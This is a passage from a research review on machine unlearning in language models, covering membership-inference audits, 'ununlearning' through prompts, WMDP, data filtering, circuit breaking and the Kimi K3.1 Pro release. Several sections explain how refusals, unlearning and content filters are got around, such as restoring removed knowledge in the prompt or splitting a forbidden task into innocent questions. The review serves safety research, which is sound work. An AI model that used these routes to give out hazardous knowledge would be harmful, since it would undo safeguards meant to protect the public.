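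A U-LiRA audit that trains hundreds of models also uses far more compute than the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that a developer could test a method thoroughly once and then reuse it, but this is safe only if the method's performance carries over to new forget sets and datasets.

### Strong attacks on language models

The PaLM 2 experiment avoided most of this computation by using a small fine-tuning dataset. It remained unclear whether strong attacks also work on text from a language model's main training phase until Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA at that scale in *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*. An earlier version, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, describes training more than 4,000 models with between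 10 million and 1 billion parameters, each on up to 50 million passages of web text. Each attack used 128 shadow models. These were ordinary membership inference attacks, with no unlearning involved.

The table shows results for models trained for one pass over their data, with the amount of data matched to model size. AUC is the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

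| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack worked, but not very well, and Hayes and colleagues could not fully explain the uneven pattern in its results. When they trained every model on the same 8.3 million passages, the larger models leaked more. Repeating the training data also increased leakage. The attack's AUC was 0.620 on a 44-million-parameter model trained for one pass over its data, and 0.744 on one trained for two passes over half as much data. Over ten passes, the AUC on a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

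Text that a membership attack correctly identified was still hard to extract. Of the 1,000 passages that LiRA rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 were. Even the most extractable of these would take about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success. Larger models reproduce much more of their training data, so the gap between identifying a passage and extracting it may be narrower for them.

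The attack's decisions about single passages were also unreliable. The published version adds that many varied so much with the randomness of training that they were statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip, even when the attack did better than chance overall.

These results make it harder to judge unlearning in language models. If an attack barely identifies a passage before unlearning, its failure afterwards is little evidence that the method worked. Testers need to report the attack's success before and after unlearning, preferably over several training runs. Models of up to 1 billion parameters are also small by current standards, and the uneven results make it risky to extrapolate to larger ones.

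### Later work on U-LiRA

Other researchers have used and extended U-LiRA. *WARP* (2025) uses it as a strong audit for attackers who see only a model's outputs. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* extends it to text as U-LiRA+. It finds that an attacker can still detect unlearned texts with very high confidence, and that unlearning can reveal more about those texts and even help an attacker reconstruct them. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, likewise conclude that existing tests underestimate the privacy risks, and propose their own per-example attack, RULI.

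Some studies use U-LiRA with very few shadow models. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) trained three unlearned and three retrained models to test methods that forget a whole class of CIFAR-10 images. The attack's accuracy ranged from about 68% against the best unlearning method to 98% against the worst. Three scores are too few to estimate a curve's mean and spread well, so a stronger version of the attack might have been more accurate. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) reports that LiRA becomes much weaker with fewer shadow models and warns that versions that use little compute skew comparisons.

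Running LiRA in full takes an average of 4.8 hours per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics processor, according to *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025). The paper also notes that a version needing less computation, which estimates only how models score an image they never trained on, is less effective. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) presents a method that uses one shadow model and outperformed versions of LiRA that used over 100 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. But in that comparison LiRA had only one model that had trained on the examples, the original, so it could not be used to estimate how scores vary among such models. The result is useful for developers who can't train more than one shadow model, but it doesn't show that one shadow model can replace a full U-LiRA audit.

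*SMI* (2026) argues against using membership inference to audit unlearning. It tested several attacks on models retrained without 5% or 10% of their data, where the correct verdict is known. LiRA and RULI produced false negatives but no false positives, and the statistical estimate that *SMI* proposes instead was the most accurate overall. *SMI* argues that even a well-trained attack adds its own errors to an audit, which is a good reason not to treat an attack's output as directly measuring how much a model has forgotten. This argument doesn't undermine the 2024 finding that population attacks miss a lot, because that finding comes from comparing two attacks on the same models. As of September 2026, *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still says LiRA is widely regarded as the closest practical approximation to a record's true exposure.

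Data poisoning experiments also provide evidence against current unlearning methods, without relying on membership inference. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers and language models on data containing examples designed to corrupt them, then tried to unlearn those examples. The methods failed to remove the harmful effects of several types of poisoning, even with a fairly large compute budget. They judged that the methods were not yet "ready for prime time" and offered limited benefit over retraining.

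## Whether unlearning can remove dangerous knowledge

Tests such as U-LiRA check whether a model has unlearned particular training examples. Some researchers hope that unlearning can also remove knowledge of a whole subject, such as how to make a biological weapon, which a model may have learned from thousands of documents. Hayes has co-written two papers that argue against relying on unlearning for this.

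### The case for unlearning as a safety measure

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge stays in the model, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around the refusals. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself, so that no jailbreak can bring it out and nobody can use the model for purposes that require it.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to measure progress toward this goal. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has roughly 3,700 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They cover knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks but leave out the most dangerous details. A developer tests a model on WMDP and on a broad exam of general knowledge, before and after unlearning. Unlearning counts as successful if the WMDP score falls and the general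 score doesn't.

Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, RMU. It trains the model further so that hazardous text produces scrambled activity inside the network while other text produces the usual activity. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) describe unlearning as a more fundamental way to guarantee safety but criticize existing methods. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which combines erasing knowledge with refusing to answer, still uses WMDP as a test.

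### How a prompt can restore unlearned knowledge

In *UnUnlearning* (2024), Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argue that even perfect unlearning would not fulfil this promise. Hayes is the second of nine authors. The paper reports no experiments. It covers only cases where a developer wants to stop a model from doing something, and explicitly excludes unlearning for privacy.

Its main example is a model that has learned six simple features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. The model combines them into three concepts. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat. A zebra is big and striped and gallops.

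Suppose a developer forbids all reasoning about tigers and uses unlearning to remove the concept completely. The model still has the concept "cat", as well as "big" and "striped", which it needs to reason about zebras. A user can write in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat and then ask about tigers. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove those concepts, which would make the model worse at reasoning about zebras.

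Shumailov and colleagues call this return of removed knowledge "ununlearning". It depends on in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task or concept from the prompt without any change to their parameters. With the right prompt, the unlearned model *M̂* gives about the same answers on the forbidden material *X̂* as the original model *M*: *M*(*X̂*) ≈ *M̂*(prompt + *X̂*).

Exact unlearning doesn't solve the problem, because even a model that was never trained on tigers contains knowledge of cats and stripes, so the same prompt works on it. Fixing the weaknesses that U-LiRA revealed in inexact methods would therefore not help.

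Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need content filtering, which checks prompts and responses while people use the model. They expect filters to have limits too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on context the filter doesn't have, and a user can split a forbidden task into questions that each look innocent. Developers could instead teach the model that a subject is off limits, but they would have to foresee the harmful uses, and a refusal can confirm to a malicious user that they are on the right track.

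### How much the user must already know

The tiger example makes ununlearning look easy because the missing knowledge fits into one short sentence. For a real technical subject, a user might have to supply many pages of correct detail, and a beginner might not know which details are missing. So unlearning could still make misuse harder, even if an expert could get around it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) make a related point about models connected to a search tool. If the tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use it without the model, so the model probably adds little.

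*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), the second paper that Hayes co-wrote, gives a reason to doubt this. It describes a user who already has a recipe for a toxic substance but doesn't understand parts of it. A model that explains those parts helps this user a great deal, even though it never supplied the recipe. More generally, a good general-purpose model makes it easier for people to use documents they have already found.

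So the reply is strongest for beginners using a model that can't search. It is weaker for people with some training, and weaker still for an AI agent that can look up the missing facts itself, because the user doesn't need to know what those facts are. Unlearning probably makes misuse harder in all these cases, but by very different amounts.

### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues published a version of their paper at NeurIPS in 2025. Hayes is one of more than 30 authors, who include lawyers, policy researchers and computer scientists. They argue that people now use "unlearning" for two different goals. Removal takes the influence of data out of a model's parameters, as retraining without that data does. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, through further training or filters around the model.

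Most unlearning methods for generative models suppress knowledge. RMU is an example, because the hazardous documents have already shaped the model's parameters and the extra training is meant to stop the model from using what it learned.

Ye and colleagues showed that suppression can leave much of a model's knowledge accessible. They tried to make a model forget facts about 200 famous people, such as Stephen King's birth year. One method trained the model to say "I don't know" to direct questions. It reduced the probability of the correct answer by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% on multiple-choice questions.

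Another method, which lowered the probability of text about the person, produced a reduction of 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 20% on multiple-choice ones. Ye and colleagues explain that this kind of training can teach a model not to write "1947" without teaching it to avoid "A", the label of the correct option. The model still had enough knowledge to choose the right letter.

Bogen and colleagues identify five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods can do:

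1. Suppression can't replace removal. The information may still be in the parameters, so suppression would probably not satisfy a law that requires a developer to remove the data.
2. Removal doesn't guarantee suppression. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed images, can still draw Mickey Mouse because its training data include people's own photographs of the character.
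3. A model is different from its outputs. A model retrained without someone's records might still infer that person's health from details in the prompt and from what it learned about similar people.
4. A model is different from the uses people make of its outputs. Someone can put a harmless-looking answer to harmful use.
5. Unlearning can have unintended consequences, such as changing the model's answers on unrelated subjects.

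*Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) provides some experimental support for the second mismatch. It finds that a language model that has unlearned one training example can still give good answers to questions based on similar examples.

The third mismatch extends ununlearning to privacy, which Shumailov and colleagues had left out. The developer in that example has kept a promise to delete the records, and a membership inference attack on those records would fail. But the person may care more about what the model can reveal than about where the model learned it.

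### Drawing a line around a dangerous subject

Bogen and colleagues respond to claims such as one in a 2024 international report on AI safety, that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities". They agree that a developer can sometimes remove data that are harmful in themselves, such as intimate images shared without consent. Most dangerous knowledge is harder to separate from the rest, which is the zebra problem on a larger scale. A high school chemistry course contains enough information to work out the formulas of some toxic molecules, but removing all of it would make a model much less useful.

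They also argue that safety depends on what the user knows and does, not only on the model. An innocent fact about a chemical reaction might be the one piece of information a knowledgeable person still needs to do harm. A model that suggests new drug molecules is useful because it reduces the expertise needed for drug discovery, but laboratory work and clinical trials are still needed to establish which of its molecules are safe for people.

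These arguments show that unlearning can't guarantee safety, not that it is useless. Bogen and colleagues accept that it may make some unsafe outputs less likely. They decline to judge whether current models help a malicious user much more than a search engine would, and the practical value of unlearning depends heavily on the answer.

They also criticize using WMDP to show that unlearning has worked, because a multiple-choice test doesn't show whether a model could reason its way to a dangerous answer with information from the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four options gives the right answer to 46% of the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model can therefore score well above chance without the knowledge.

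Bogen and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Policymakers should treat unlearning as one tool among several, alongside usage policies and licenses.
- Researchers should test a method against the particular law or harm it is meant to address.
- Evaluations should cover the whole system, including its filters. This matters especially for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the people who run them have to add any filters themselves.
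- Courts and regulators should ask whether a company made a reasonable effort, since perfect results are unrealistic.
- Nobody should expect a model that can do "everything but X". A toaster can't design a weapon, but it can't do much else besides make toast.

The fourth recommendation is based partly on a forecast that technical unlearning methods are unlikely to improve much soon. Research on filtering training data has since made progress on one part of the problem, but not on ununlearning.

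### Models that never learned the subject

Filtering hazardous text out of the data before training is the purest form of removal, because the model never sees what the filter catches. This differs from content filtering, which acts on prompts and responses. The main advantage of data filtering is durability, since further training often brings unlearned knowledge back quickly, while models that never had the knowledge take longer to acquire it.

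O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. These made up 8% to 9% of all documents. On a version of the WMDP biology test that hides the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

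The researchers then tested what happens when the prompt supplies the missing information. They used a language model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered model.

This result supports the central claim of Shumailov and colleagues, because these models had hardly any of the knowledge to begin with. But the test was easy. The abstract contained the answer, so the models mostly had to read and repeat it. The tiger argument also requires a model to combine a new definition with other things it knows, which this experiment did not measure.

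O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, which, like RMU, suppresses knowledge by disrupting a model's processing of hazardous text. It worked better than removal when the prompt contained the answer, because the models still resisted answering correctly. Shumailov and colleagues had written that no unlearning method could perform better than a model that never saw the forbidden knowledge. That is true of removal, but suppression can do better because it also affects how the model handles text in the prompt.

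Circuit breaking and data filtering therefore fail in different situations. Further training undoes circuit breaking much more easily than it undoes data filtering. Combining the two gave better protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the information.

The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could leave hazardous knowledge out of the model and supply it through a database that only trusted users can access. A vaccine researcher, for example, would then get full answers that other users would not.

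### Will filtering keep working as models grow?

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to answer this using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered either individual words and phrases or whole documents from the training data, and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model with word-level filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

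Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse. A much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that a filter misses, or from a few examples that a search tool has found and placed in the prompt. As an early precedent, researchers could get GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to produce basic French with the right prompt, even though it trained on English documents that only occasionally contained a French phrase.

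They still think filtering would help in that case. A model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about the forbidden subject, which would give a classifier more text to check for misuse. This is a good answer to ununlearning for models a company runs itself, if the model writes out its reasoning. It doesn't help with a downloaded model, because the person running it can leave out the classifier.

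Labeling is another difficulty, since a filter has to recognize hazardous text among billions of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tolerates more labeling errors than filtering does. During training, examples labeled as hazardous can change only a small set of parameters, which the developer sets to zero at the end. Unlabeled examples on the same subject change mostly the same parameters, so much of what the model learns from them disappears too.

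Shilov and colleagues tested this method by removing knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and it balanced forgetting biology with keeping other knowledge better than data filtering did. They cite *UnUnlearning* and expect their method to have the same weakness to prompts, but defend it as one layer of protection among several. O'Brien and colleagues take the same position.

All of this evidence comes from fairly small models and from substitutes for dangerous knowledge. How long the effects of filtering last also varies. *DETER* (2026) reports that its filtered models, which had up to about 1 billion parameters, regained medical knowledge after a little further training, and that adding suppression during the original training made them more resistant to relearning it.

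### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A much larger example came in October 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of about 3 trillion parameters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training because it didn't want to extend what freely available models can do. It also trained a version without these cuts for comparison. The table shows the results on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

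| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they undid only about a sixth of its improvement over its predecessor, Kimi K3, and the released model is still far better at hacking. One likely reason is that Moonshot wanted a strong coding model, and a model that is good at finding and fixing errors in code has most of the skills it needs to exploit them.

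Another possible explanation is that the new model had already learned about cyberattacks from the original data, and cutting such material from later training could not remove that knowledge. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in the training that came afterwards. The result is therefore weak evidence about what filtering from the start would achieve for hacking. It does show that a developer can remove the obviously dangerous material from a stage of training and still release a model with most of the dangerous skill.

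### Content filters have weaknesses too

Content filters, unlike removal, can respond to information that arrives in a prompt. But a filter has to recognize the subject it blocks, so, as Bogen and colleagues point out, the system may have to keep information that the developer wanted to remove from the model. Hayes, Carlini and others found in 2025 that many defenses, including filters, fail against determined attackers.

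*UnUnlearning* therefore argues that content filters are necessary, but expresses doubt that they are sufficient. A company that controls access to its model can use both unlearning and filtering, so that an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge and get it past a filter. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on filtering. Removal matters most for these models, even though nobody can stop users from putting the missing knowledge back into the prompt.
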